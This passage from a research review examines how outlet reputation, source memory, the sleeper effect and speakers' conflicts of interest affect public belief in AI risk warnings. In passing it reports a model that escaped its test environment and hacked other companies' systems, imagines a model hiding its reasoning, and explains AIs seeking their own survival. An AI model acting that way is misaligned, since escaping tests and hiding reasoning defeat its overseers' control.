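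The openers also came before the claims, the order in which Pratkanis and colleagues found almost no sleeper effect. Perhaps a single excited word does not make people argue with a headline as they would if they knew the publisher was dishonest. They may just mark the claim down at first for its tone. Petrova also reports that the researchers could not tell whether the doubt faded or the sensational wording made the claim easier to remember. Either way, a recovery means that sensational wording stops reducing belief in the claim after a few weeks, not necessarily that readers end up believing it more than if the outlet had worded it calmly.

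Raw Story's "Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified" is a headline of this kind. If American readers respond to claims about AI as the Chinese participants did to claims about health, some who dismissed the headline in November will take its claim more seriously by January.

On a news site, doubt can also come from other readers. *Sleeper effect from below* (Heinbach, Ziegele and Quiring, 2018) extended research on the sleeper effect to comments under news articles as well as to the credibility of the outlet. Earlier studies had found that critical comments turn readers against the article's position. Comments usually appear below the article, so readers see the criticism after the arguments, and this order favours a later recovery of the article's persuasive effect.

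### Learning the outlet before or after the claim

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, varied when readers learned about a reporter's credibility. They had 435 people in Britain, aged 18 to 32, read a made-up news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One reporter blamed a drug company for dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Each reporter was either a professional journalist with an example of accurate work or a blogger with an example of misleading work. Half of the participants learned this just before reading the reporter's statement. The others learned it only after answering questions about what they thought had happened.

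About 45 minutes later, participants said how far they agreed that the company was to blame. Those who had known about the reporters in advance agreed more if the accusation came from the journalist than from the blogger. Among those who learned afterwards, the source made no difference. When asked directly, they still judged the journalist more credible, but they did not use this to revise what they already thought about the company.

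Hey and colleagues expected that learning late about a reporter's bad record might still affect judgments briefly, so they chose a delay of 45 minutes, which they thought was long enough for the effect to wear off. Their result fits the older research, since doubts shape people's understanding of an event if they have them while reading, but leave little lasting trace if they arrive after the claim.

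The study probably overstates how much an outlet's name matters when it comes first. Participants read a 30-word description of each reporter on a separate screen, whereas a logo is easy to miss. They also answered nine questions about the event after each reporter's statement, which made them think harder about it than most people do about a news story.

### Remembering the outlet

Readers can use an outlet's reputation later only if they remember the outlet. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, tested memory for a similar kind of label by showing 122 German students 80 statements about invented products, each labelled as an advertisement or as a finding from an independent testing institute. After about ten minutes of memorising digits, the students took a surprise test.

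The researchers used a mathematical model to separate real memory from lucky guesses. When students recognised a statement, the chance that they also remembered its label was between 2% and 37%, depending on the kind of statement and label. In a second experiment with 111 students, it was between 0% and 24%. The students remembered the trustworthy label somewhat better than the advertising label, so there was no sign that people take special care to remember which sources to distrust. The labels also lost much of their influence. In the first experiment, the institute's name raised the credibility of plausible statements by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when students first read them, but by only 0.27 points at the test, almost entirely because ratings of the institute's statements fell.

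Eighty statements in a row are easier to mix up than a few striking news stories, and the labels did not name real news outlets. But someone scrolling through a feed may see dozens of headlines in one sitting. Older research on the sleeper effect also suggests that most people forget the discounting cue. Kumkale and Albarracín found 11 data sets that recorded how many people could still recall it at the later measurement. The share was below 10% in ten of them and 36% in the other.

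When students had forgotten a statement's label, they guessed it from the content. They tended to attribute implausible statements to advertising and plausible ones to the institute, although Bell and colleagues had assigned the labels at random. According to the mismatch account, a trusted outlet helps most when a claim sounds unlikely, but readers will later tend to credit such a claim to a poor source once they forget the outlet. Someone who believed in November that an AI system had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a respected outlet reported it, might later remember it as a dubious story from somewhere online.

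Forgetting the outlet would change belief even in a reader who reasoned perfectly. In the earlier example, a report raised belief from 0.20 to 0.60 when the reader thought the outlet careful, but only to 0.23 when the reader thought it alarmist. If the reader then forgets the outlet, and thinks a typical outlet's report has a likelihood ratio of 3, belief should settle at 0.43 in both cases, falling from 0.60 or rising from 0.23.

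### Outlet names in feeds and AI answers

Some people who read a claim in an AI-generated answer never learn which outlet it came from. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 54% of people across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. A third said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Only 6% used AI systems specifically to get news each week, but that was twice the share of a year earlier and is probably higher now.

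These numbers measure how often people follow links, not how often they notice an outlet's name, which they may see in an answer without clicking. But many answers put their sources after the text or behind a small icon. For a reader who has already formed a view of the story, this is late disclosure, and the waterworks experiment suggests the name will then have little lasting effect.

If the source isn't named, the effect depends on what readers assume about it. Before they knew who was speaking, participants in Hey and colleagues' experiment gave the accusation about as much weight as if it had come from the professional journalist. Kumkale and Albarracín likewise found that messages without a source were at first as persuasive as those from credible sources, presumably because participants assumed the source was sound. But when Bell and colleagues showed the German students some of the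 product statements without a label, the students rated them about as low as advertisements. People seem to assume whatever source is normal for the setting, so they trust an unattributed statement in a news report and doubt one in a list of product claims.

People may treat a chatbot's answer more like a news report. About half of the people who had seen AI-generated search answers told the Reuters Institute that they trusted them, although many said they look elsewhere to check answers on subjects such as health and politics. If a chatbot summarises TMZ's version of the story about unsafe models without naming TMZ, the user starts without the doubt that the name would have caused, which the sleeper effect would take weeks to remove. Leaving out Axios' name likewise removes the support it would have given the original story, so the careful report and the careless copy look alike. Later,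 the user may also remember the claim as something that ChatGPT said.

### An AI warning in a sensational outlet

These experiments dealt with subjects such as working hours, health and student elections, so applying them to AI is an inference. A reader who distrusts TMZ might open its story about models "too powerful to ever release". The logo is at the top of the page, so the reader sees the cue first. The article is short and gives few reasons, which leaves little to think about and remember. The cue is the outlet's reputation, not a statement that the story is false. In the older studies, this combination produced a gain close to zero. The reader will probably be no more convinced in January than in November, and may have forgotten the story altogether.

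A sleeper effect would be more likely if readers learned about the source after the claim had convinced them. Suppose a reader sees a screenshot of a long, detailed account of how a model hid its reasoning, reads it closely because the subject worries them, and finds it convincing. A friend then tells them that it comes from a site that makes things up. The reader drops the idea, but a month later remembers the account and not the friend's remark. Screenshots and reposts make this order more likely than it was when people bought a newspaper and saw its name first. Even so, the best laboratory conditions produced a gain of only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

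A test with AI claims would need a control group that never sees the warning, even more than most studies do, because a new model or a serious incident might shift public opinion between the two measurements. Fewer than half of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín pooled had such a group, and in those that did, opinion drifted on its own by as much as the average sleeper effect. Opinion about AI could move much further in 54 days. The test would also need many more people than the older studies, where a median of 27 received discounted messages, too few to detect a small effect. Asking participants at the end where they had read the warning would show whether their belief had changed because they forgot the outlet or because they had learned something new about AI.

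## Experiments on outlets and messengers of AI claims

Several experiments have varied the content of messages about AI, and a few have varied the messenger. No published experiment appears to have attributed the same AI warning to different outlets. The closest ones either changed the outlet and the content together or described the messengers too vaguely for people to trust or distrust them.

### The first surveys

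The earliest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, it ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruiting American and Dutch adults through the website Prolific. Each survey tested a different article or video about the danger of AI, and participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching it.

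One question asked participants to rank three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The researchers counted a person's awareness as raised if they added AI to the list afterwards or moved it up. By this measure, each item raised awareness in 26% to 64% of participants. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, again with 50 people per item but this time only in the United States. The table gives the average changes.

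| Outlet | Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | *How to stop AI going rogue* | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | Computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | New York University's Gary Marcus on the need for a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time* | Essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calling for a shutdown | 11 | 1.3 |
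| *Time* | Essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on why uncontrollable AI looks more likely | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News | Article about an AI "godfather" who thought extinction "not inconceivable" | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News | Video of the White House responding to concerns about AI | 8 | 0.7 |

Awareness rose in 52% of the people who saw *The Economist*'s item, in 48% of those who saw CNN's item, CNBC's item or Yudkowsky's *Time* essay, and in about 30% of those who saw either item from Fox News. More than 80% of those who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time* expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The researchers concluded that reputable outlets are better at raising awareness of the risk.

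### Whether trust explains the gap

With 50 people per item, these numbers are rough. The 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox News has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 41 points, and even that interval understates the uncertainty because it compares the best of seven items with the worst. If all seven had been equally effective, each raising awareness in 42% of people, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 19 points between the best and the worst, and a gap of 22 or more in just over a quarter of such studies.

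The two Fox items probably did do worse as a pair. They raised awareness in about 30 of 100 people, compared with 98 of 200 for the four items that did best, and the interval for that gap is roughly 8 to 30 points. But the Fox items also differed from the others in content. Russell and Marcus argued on television that AI development was dangerous enough to pause. The Fox video showed the White House responding to such worries, and a viewer could reasonably have concluded that the government was dealing with the problem. Nobody tested whether Russell would have been less persuasive on Fox.

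Trust in the outlet is a poor explanation for differences between items from the same outlet. Both essays appeared in *Time*, yet Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of extinction by 11 points and the other by 4, a gap as wide as any between outlets. A CNN video featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking, tested in the December round, did much better than the CNN video tested in April. People commenting on the first set of results disagreed about why. One credited Hawking's reputation, while another thought that James Barrat, who also appeared, was an excellent speaker. A *Washington Post* article from the first round raised awareness far less than readers' trust in the paper would have predicted. Longer articles also tended to do better, and article length is a difference between outlets that is unrelated to their reputations.

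The sample may also have included few Trump voters. A commenter pointed out that 74% of Prolific's American participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. If the surveys matched that pool, only about 13 of the 50 people who saw each Fox item had voted for Trump, so the results are weak evidence of how Fox's own audience responds to an AI warning on Fox.

There was also no control group. Participants listed what might end humanity, saw an item about AI doing so, and listed the threats again a few minutes later. Many must have guessed what the researchers were hoping for. This probably inflated the effect of every item, especially items that discussed extinction plainly.

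The second set of results, on a moratorium, has the same weakness. The Existential Risk Observatory asked whether AI labs should pause training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked whether the government should impose a pause if the labs did not act quickly.

| Answered "yes" | Before | After, all items | After CNBC | After CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
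| Labs should pause | 24% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| Government should impose a pause | 22% | 35% | 52% | 44% |

Fox News was again the exception, with fewer people saying yes after seeing its coverage. Participants also rated how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points for CNN and for Yudkowsky's essay, but by only 0.1 for the Fox article and 0.3 for the Fox video. Marcus on CNBC and Russell on CNN had argued for the policy in the question, so it is unsurprising that their items came out on top. Still, the results show that a single argument for a pause could win over a fair number of people who had been unsure or opposed, at least for a few minutes.

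Many more Americans now think of AI as a possible cause of human extinction than did then. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes, and the share who mention AI or something like it unprompted rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group warns that the 34% means little on its own, but it used the same method throughout, and the rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. In 2023, extinction by AI was a new idea to most participants. On the mismatch account, a trusted outlet should have raised belief in the claim more then than it would now, and a distrusted outlet should be able to lower belief more now than it could then.

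### One text, two messengers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied the message and its source separately. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts on AI and the environment, or no text. The positive text gave estimates that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. The negative text compared the electricity needed to put AI into every Google search with Ireland's annual consumption. The positive and negative texts each had two versions, identical except that one credited the information to a scientific study or a scientist and the other to "a recent news article".

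Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the average from that baseline.

| Text | Credited to science | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the positive text to the negative one moved belief by about 50 points, while switching the messenger moved it by no more than 2. The messenger significantly affected only one of more than a dozen outcomes. The positive text increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more when it came from scientists. With that many outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues see their results as consistent with an earlier experiment by Hafner and colleagues on home heating, in which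 the message mattered a lot but which of four messengers delivered it did not.

These results don't rule out an effect of outlets on belief in AI claims, mainly because the texts cited only "a recent news article." They linked to their sources (the broadcaster Euronews, for the negative news version) but did not name them. Readers who trust Fox News and distrust CNN, or the reverse, therefore had no outlet name to react to. If people imagined the kind of news they normally read, most would have imagined a source they trusted.

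The two messengers also conveyed the same information. The news version reported research, including percentages and terawatt-hours, so a reader who trusted scientists had reason to believe either version. The older experiments that found large source effects compared a credible source with a discredited one, whereas most people would regard both of these as respectable. If some readers found the news article less convincing than the scientist and others found it more convincing, those reactions could also cancel out and leave an overall difference close to zero.

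Sample size is a smaller but not negligible concern here. Each group had about 430 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time. About 40% of the time, the experiment would have missed a difference of 0.15, which is the low end of the effect that a familiar outlet's name seems to have for an ordinary headline.

The texts changed support for policies much less than they changed belief. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies started at 42 on the same 200-point scale. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, under a fifth of its effect on belief. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points, which could be chance. Support rose most, by 7.6 points, when the negative text came from a scientist, but the messenger made no reliable difference to support for regulation overall. Support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating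 and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the positive text and fell by 6.3 after the negative one. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, so its readers had just learned why such a subsidy might be worthwhile.

The negative text, which was about electricity use, also made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, a subject it never mentioned. A modest, checkable claim about one harm may therefore affect belief in larger, less checkable ones. Readers of each of the four texts also rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing.

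### Experiments that changed the message

Other experiments on AI kept the source fixed or left it out. In May 2024, researchers gave a national sample of Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, covering jobs, health care, public safety and education. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.2 points, while the article on benefits had no effect on support. Brodeur and colleagues also found that bad news affected beliefs more than good news did.

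*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

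Support for specific policies matched the statements' arguments less closely. All three statements slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education spending, even the optimistic one, which had argued for promoting the technology. Perhaps simply being reminded of the subject makes people want something done about it.

Battiston and colleagues also measured political action by offering participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org, one for each outlook. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did, so asking only about willingness would have overstated signing more than tenfold. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign, and reading the pessimistic one did not make them more willing.

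Both the optimistic and the pessimistic statement moved people more when it went against their initial view of AI, so the statements brought opinions closer together. Vaccine corrections attributed to one party's leaders worked only on that party's supporters and pushed opinions apart. Battiston and colleagues invented their statements so that nobody would attribute them to a real leader. The same words from Donald Trump or a prominent Democrat might also have pushed opinions apart.

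In the first experiment in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), conducted in Germany, 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors did. One version stressed the benefits and another the risks. The article also described the chatbot in human terms such as warmth, in machine terms such as precision, or in neither.

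When the AI was described neutrally, people who had read about the benefits trusted it 0.43 points more, on a seven-point scale, than people who had read about the risks. The machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points among people who had read about the risks, and by almost nothing among those who had read about the benefits. In a second experiment, 868 people read a framed article and then talked to a chatbot. This time the framing had no direct effect on what they thought of the chatbot. Giving the chatbot a human name and face made people feel more of a relationship with it but did not make them trust it more.

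These cues are about the AI the article covers, not the article's publisher, so they are not evidence about outlets. But the pattern in the first experiment resembles one in the research on outlet names, where a reassuring cue has the most effect when the text itself leaves people in doubt.

Many arguments about catastrophic AI risk are unfamiliar even to specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about safety concepts and their reactions to safety arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that highly capable AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, as a means to those goals. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. If so few experts know the idea, hardly any lay readers will, so they probably rely more on whoever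 presents the argument.

### Speakers with and without their names

Two American studies from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of the speaker, although neither randomized who the speaker was. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations about AI from five public figures with the names removed.

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
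|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring huge gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America should cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

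The percentages show how popular the quotations were without names attached. A full messenger experiment would also show the same quotations, with the names, to a second, randomly chosen group. Some of the results might change a good deal. A Democrat who agrees with Hawley's attack on a rich elite may hesitate on learning that a Republican senator wrote it, and a Republican may like it more. Almost nobody could object to the Pope's sentence, so his name would have less effect.

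Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script left out the three men and described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and both groups now took the future dangers seriously.

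Engagious reads this as evidence that a real event persuades people and famous names do not. That seems likely, but the comparison is loose because the two rounds took place weeks apart and the firm also rewrote other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. In both rounds participants supported specific safeguards, such as mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", and in the first round they did so whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The credibility of the warning may not have mattered much for those policies.

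### The missing experiment

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, describe the design closest to what is needed. In a representative American survey, they randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models, but not warnings that developers may lose control of a model. The abstract does not report the results.

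A direct test of outlets would give everyone an identical report and vary only the name above it. Researchers have done this with political news by making a real story appear to come from either CNN or Fox News. Viewers treated the label as a sign of the story's slant, especially those whose politics were at odds with the channel's. In a more recent experiment with 2,011 Americans, researchers put the names of Fox News, MSNBC, CBS or an invented "AI News" on the same stories. People strongly preferred outlets on their own side, whether or not the subject was divisive, and rated the AI outlet as poorly as one from the other side. That experiment was about news written by AI, not news about AI, but the same method could test AI risk claims with little change.

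Putting a false outlet label on a story deceives participants. Researchers studying AI news could avoid this by using a claim that several outlets really published, since outlets often copy one another. For example, two sentences on what employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear could truthfully carry the name of Axios, Raw Story or TMZ. To test better-known outlets, researchers could use a news agency report that both CNN and Fox News had run. One group should see the text with no outlet named, and another should read about an unrelated topic.

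Researchers should then ask participants separately whether the employees are afraid, how powerful the models are, and whether anyone can control them. The outlet's name will probably affect answers to the first question most, so an experiment with a single question about "AI risk" could miss its effect entirely.

Researchers would also have to record each person's party and trust in the outlets before showing them anything. Suppose CNN's name raises belief by 0.15 standard deviations among Democrats and lowers it by the same amount among Republicans. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, and someone who looked only at the average would report that the name doesn't matter.

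To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two labels, researchers need about 700 people per label. If the label shifts belief by 0.15 among one party's supporters and not at all among the other's, detecting that difference between the parties takes about 5,600 people in total, even with only two labels. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys had 50 people per item, so they could have detected only very large effects.

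Surveying participants again some weeks later would show whether the effect of the name lasts, but the study would need even more people at the start. About a third of the participants in the experiment with the invented outlet "24hr Nation" dropped out over its three rounds. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 8,500 people to keep 5,600. Repeated surveys on AI are still feasible. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers a human or an AI "boss" and tracked their attitudes over three rounds. Working for the AI did not change the workers' views on using AI in public decisions, but information about AI did, even when it contradicted their own experience.

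Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only part of an outlet's influence, because outlets also choose which AI stories to run. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets by political leaning and found that the AI risks they covered differed by far more than chance would explain. One outlet's readers may hear mostly about biased algorithms, while another's hear mostly about chatbots that favour left-leaning newspapers. Researchers could measure the effect of these choices by adding groups who read each outlet's own AI coverage for a week. Those groups would differ in both the outlet's name and the content, as the Existential Risk Observatory's did, but comparing them with the groups given identical text would show how much of the difference came from the name.

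## Speakers with a stake in AI

The people outlets quote about AI often work for an AI company, own shares in one or have recently left one. They know things that outsiders cannot, but they may gain or lose money, work or reputation depending on who believes them. A reader who trusts the outlet completely still has to decide how much to trust the speaker.

### How the speaker and the outlet combine

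A speaker may warn of a danger that doesn't exist, or an outlet may report a warning that the speaker never gave. Suppose careful and careless speakers both warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real, but if it isn't, the careful speaker warns with probability 0.1 and the careless one with probability 0.6. Careful and careless outlets both report a warning with probability 0.6 if the speaker gave one. If the speaker didn't, the careful outlet still reports one with probability 0.05 and the careless outlet with probability 0.4. The table shows how likely a reader who starts out giving the danger a probability of 0.20 should think it is after seeing a single report or the speaker's own words.

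| | Report in a careful outlet | Report in a careless outlet | Speaker's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful speaker | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Careless speaker | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The less careful of the speaker and the outlet limits how credible a claim is, and the other's care adds little. When readers can see the speaker's own words, for instance in a post on X, the outlet can vouch for little except who the speaker is. At the other extreme, readers of the Axios story knew nothing about its anonymous employees beyond what Axios told them.

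People may give more weight to a person than to an outlet. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, concluded from earlier research that an outlet's credibility seems to affect belief in false claims less than a person's does. Because the earlier studies used different claims, they also ran a direct test, described below.

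### Trust in companies, officials and journalists

The trust figures for these groups come from separate surveys with different questions, so small differences between them mean little. In a 2025 Edelman Trust Institute survey of 28 countries, 76% of people trusted scientists, 54% journalists and 49% government leaders (cited in Nature, 2026). In the United States, majorities of both parties told Pew in February 2026 that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even larger majorities lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrust both AI and the executives promoting it.

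People can distrust companies without wanting them out of the AI field. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 52.1% of Americans supported industry funding for AI research, although 69.5% thought that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes.

Scientists are highly trusted on average, but trust in them also differs by party in the United States. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the gap is far wider than before the COVID-19 pandemic, because Republicans have lost confidence in scientists while Democrats' views have hardly changed.

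### AI scientists and climate scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked nationally representative samples of American adults to rate climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5. They asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about the other two groups in February 2024 and February 2025. The table gives some of the latest ratings for each group, and higher numbers are more favourable.

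| | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.91 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 3.62 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.19 | 3.31 | 2.67 |
| Unbiased in their area | 3.24 | 3.31 | 2.79 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.85 | 2.99 | 2.33 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all qualities | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.28 |

AI scientists received the lowest ratings overall. The public thinks they are nearly as competent as other scientists (a gap of 0.26 points) but trusts them much less (a gap of 0.59). People may well suspect that AI scientists have something to sell, though Walter and colleagues didn't ask why. Their lowest score was for unintended consequences. This could make their warnings easier to believe, since an AI scientist who says the technology may go wrong is agreeing with what the audience already thinks.

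The political divide over AI scientists was much smaller than for the other two groups. In 2025, ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. Liberals rated all three groups higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists had shrunk from 0.48 to 0.28 in a year.

Walter and colleagues also found that outlet use and ideology together explained 49% of the variation in Americans' views of climate science and 38% for science in general, but only 7% for AI in 2025. Heavier use of Fox News went with lower ratings of climate scientists, while its link with ratings of AI scientists was too weak to distinguish from chance. They had recorded people's news habits in March 2023, nearly two years before the last survey in early 2025, so some of those habits will have changed. But the same delay did not weaken the link for science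 in general, so it is unlikely to explain the result for AI. These findings are correlations, and they concern opinions of scientists, not belief in particular claims.

Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". In the Pew figures from a year later, Democrats were more doubtful of AI companies than Republicans were. This doesn't directly contradict Walter, because someone can think well of scientists who study AI and badly of the companies that employ many of them.

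### Admission or advertising

When an AI company or one of its employees says that AI is dangerous, there are two common ways to read it. Some people see an admission against interest, because the warning invites regulation and frightens customers, and the speaker would be unlikely to give it without believing it. Others see advertising, because the warning implies that the product is very powerful, which appeals to investors.

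Some commentators took the first view of the warning that the researcher Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) gave most weight to the support Coxon got from people still working there. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) made a similar point about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". If the chief executive agrees, the facts are presumably not in dispute. But Amodei also published a plan to keep building, so he gave up less by agreeing than Coxon did by resigning.

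In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and predictions of utopia as two forms of the same hype. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the company, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on his fears about AI. The article *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* objects that a clever strategy like that would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government.

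Interpretations of an AI company's warning differ over how often the company would give it if there were no danger. Suppose the company would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. The warning then raises a reader's belief in the danger from 0.20 to 0.71. If the company would warn with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, because warnings help its sales, belief rises only to 0.23. Since a company can also profit from a true warning, a selfish motive weakens the evidence only to the extent that it would lead the company to warn when there was no danger.

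The wording of a claim matters too. "Our next model may be too powerful to release" is alarming, but it also flatters the company and could serve as advertising. "Our model broke into another company's computers while we were testing it" is much less flattering and exposes the company to an angry victim. The same company can make both kinds of statement in one week, so it helps to consider what the speaker stands to lose from each one.

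Speakers are more persuasive when they go against their own side, as Young and de‐Wit found with fictional politicians. But readers may disagree about whether a warning helps or hurts an AI company, so the same warning may persuade some and put off others.

### What disclosing an interest does

Ecker and colleagues tested whether readers rely less on a claim after learning about the speaker's stake in it. In their first experiment, 292 Americans read invented news articles. In one version of an article about the menopause, a researcher claimed that a blood-pressure drug also relieved menopausal symptoms. In another version, a gynaecologist added that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker and that readers should disregard the claim. About a minute later, participants answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

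Readers' average score was 6.87 when nobody challenged the claim and 4.11 when the article never made it. Revealing the conflict of interest lowered the score to 5.17, undoing about 60% of the claim's effect. Saying that the claim was false lowered it further, to 4.62, and doing both lowered it to 4.17, which removed almost all of the effect.

The second experiment, with 564 people, compared a person with an invented outlet called *Frontier Magazine*. Some readers learned that the source had a conflict of interest, and others that it had a history of false and misleading claims.

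| What readers learned | Claim from a person | Claim from an outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Article without the claim | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| Claim, unchallenged | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| Claim, then a conflict of interest | 5.09 | 5.18 |
| Claim, then a poor track record | 4.71 | 5.30 |

A conflict of interest damaged the credibility of people and outlets about equally. A bad record hurt people's credibility slightly more than outlets', perhaps because readers expect any outlet to get some things wrong. Readers also became less willing to believe new claims from the same source. When the source had a conflict of interest, belief fell from 5.86 to 4.60 for a person and from 5.89 to 4.70 for an outlet. Ecker and colleagues had expected a conflict of interest to do more damage than a bad record, because it gives a specific reason for doubt, but it did not.

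An earlier study by Barnes and colleagues found that attacking a scientist's honesty reduced belief in their claims, while attacking their competence had no effect. The public rates AI scientists as competent but not especially trustworthy, so an accusation of dishonesty would damage their credibility, and people already half believe it.

These large effects seem to conflict with the waterworks experiment, in which learning about a reporter's credibility after the statement made no difference. But Ecker and colleagues disclosed the conflict of interest right after the claim and tied it to that claim, while people in the waterworks study had already answered questions about the event when they learned about the reporter. A reporter who wants readers to consider a speaker's shares should probably mention them beside the quotation.

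Reports of lobbying can similarly weaken a party's influence on its supporters. In three experiments, Robison (2021), *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, had about 5,000 American party supporters read about a proposal on air traffic control or state taxes. Hearing that their own party backed the proposal raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. When the article added that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party, the rise was about 4 points. Whether the money came from companies or labour unions made little difference, even when the group was a traditional ally of the party. In a fourth experiment, the rise shrank only from 12 points to 10, so the effect is less dependable than the first three suggest.

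Robison found in one of the experiments that people who heard about the lobbying followed their party less, but they expected the proposal to work about as well as other participants did. Someone who learns that an AI company is lobbying for a safety law may likewise turn against the law but still believe the danger is real.

In all these experiments, the speaker stood to gain if people believed the claim. The drug company's researcher praised the drug, and the lobbyists got the policy they wanted. None of the experiments used claims about AI, but they suggest that readers would discount an AI warning they took for advertising. They don't show how people respond when a speaker discloses an interest that the warning would harm.

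### Jacob Coxon's resignation

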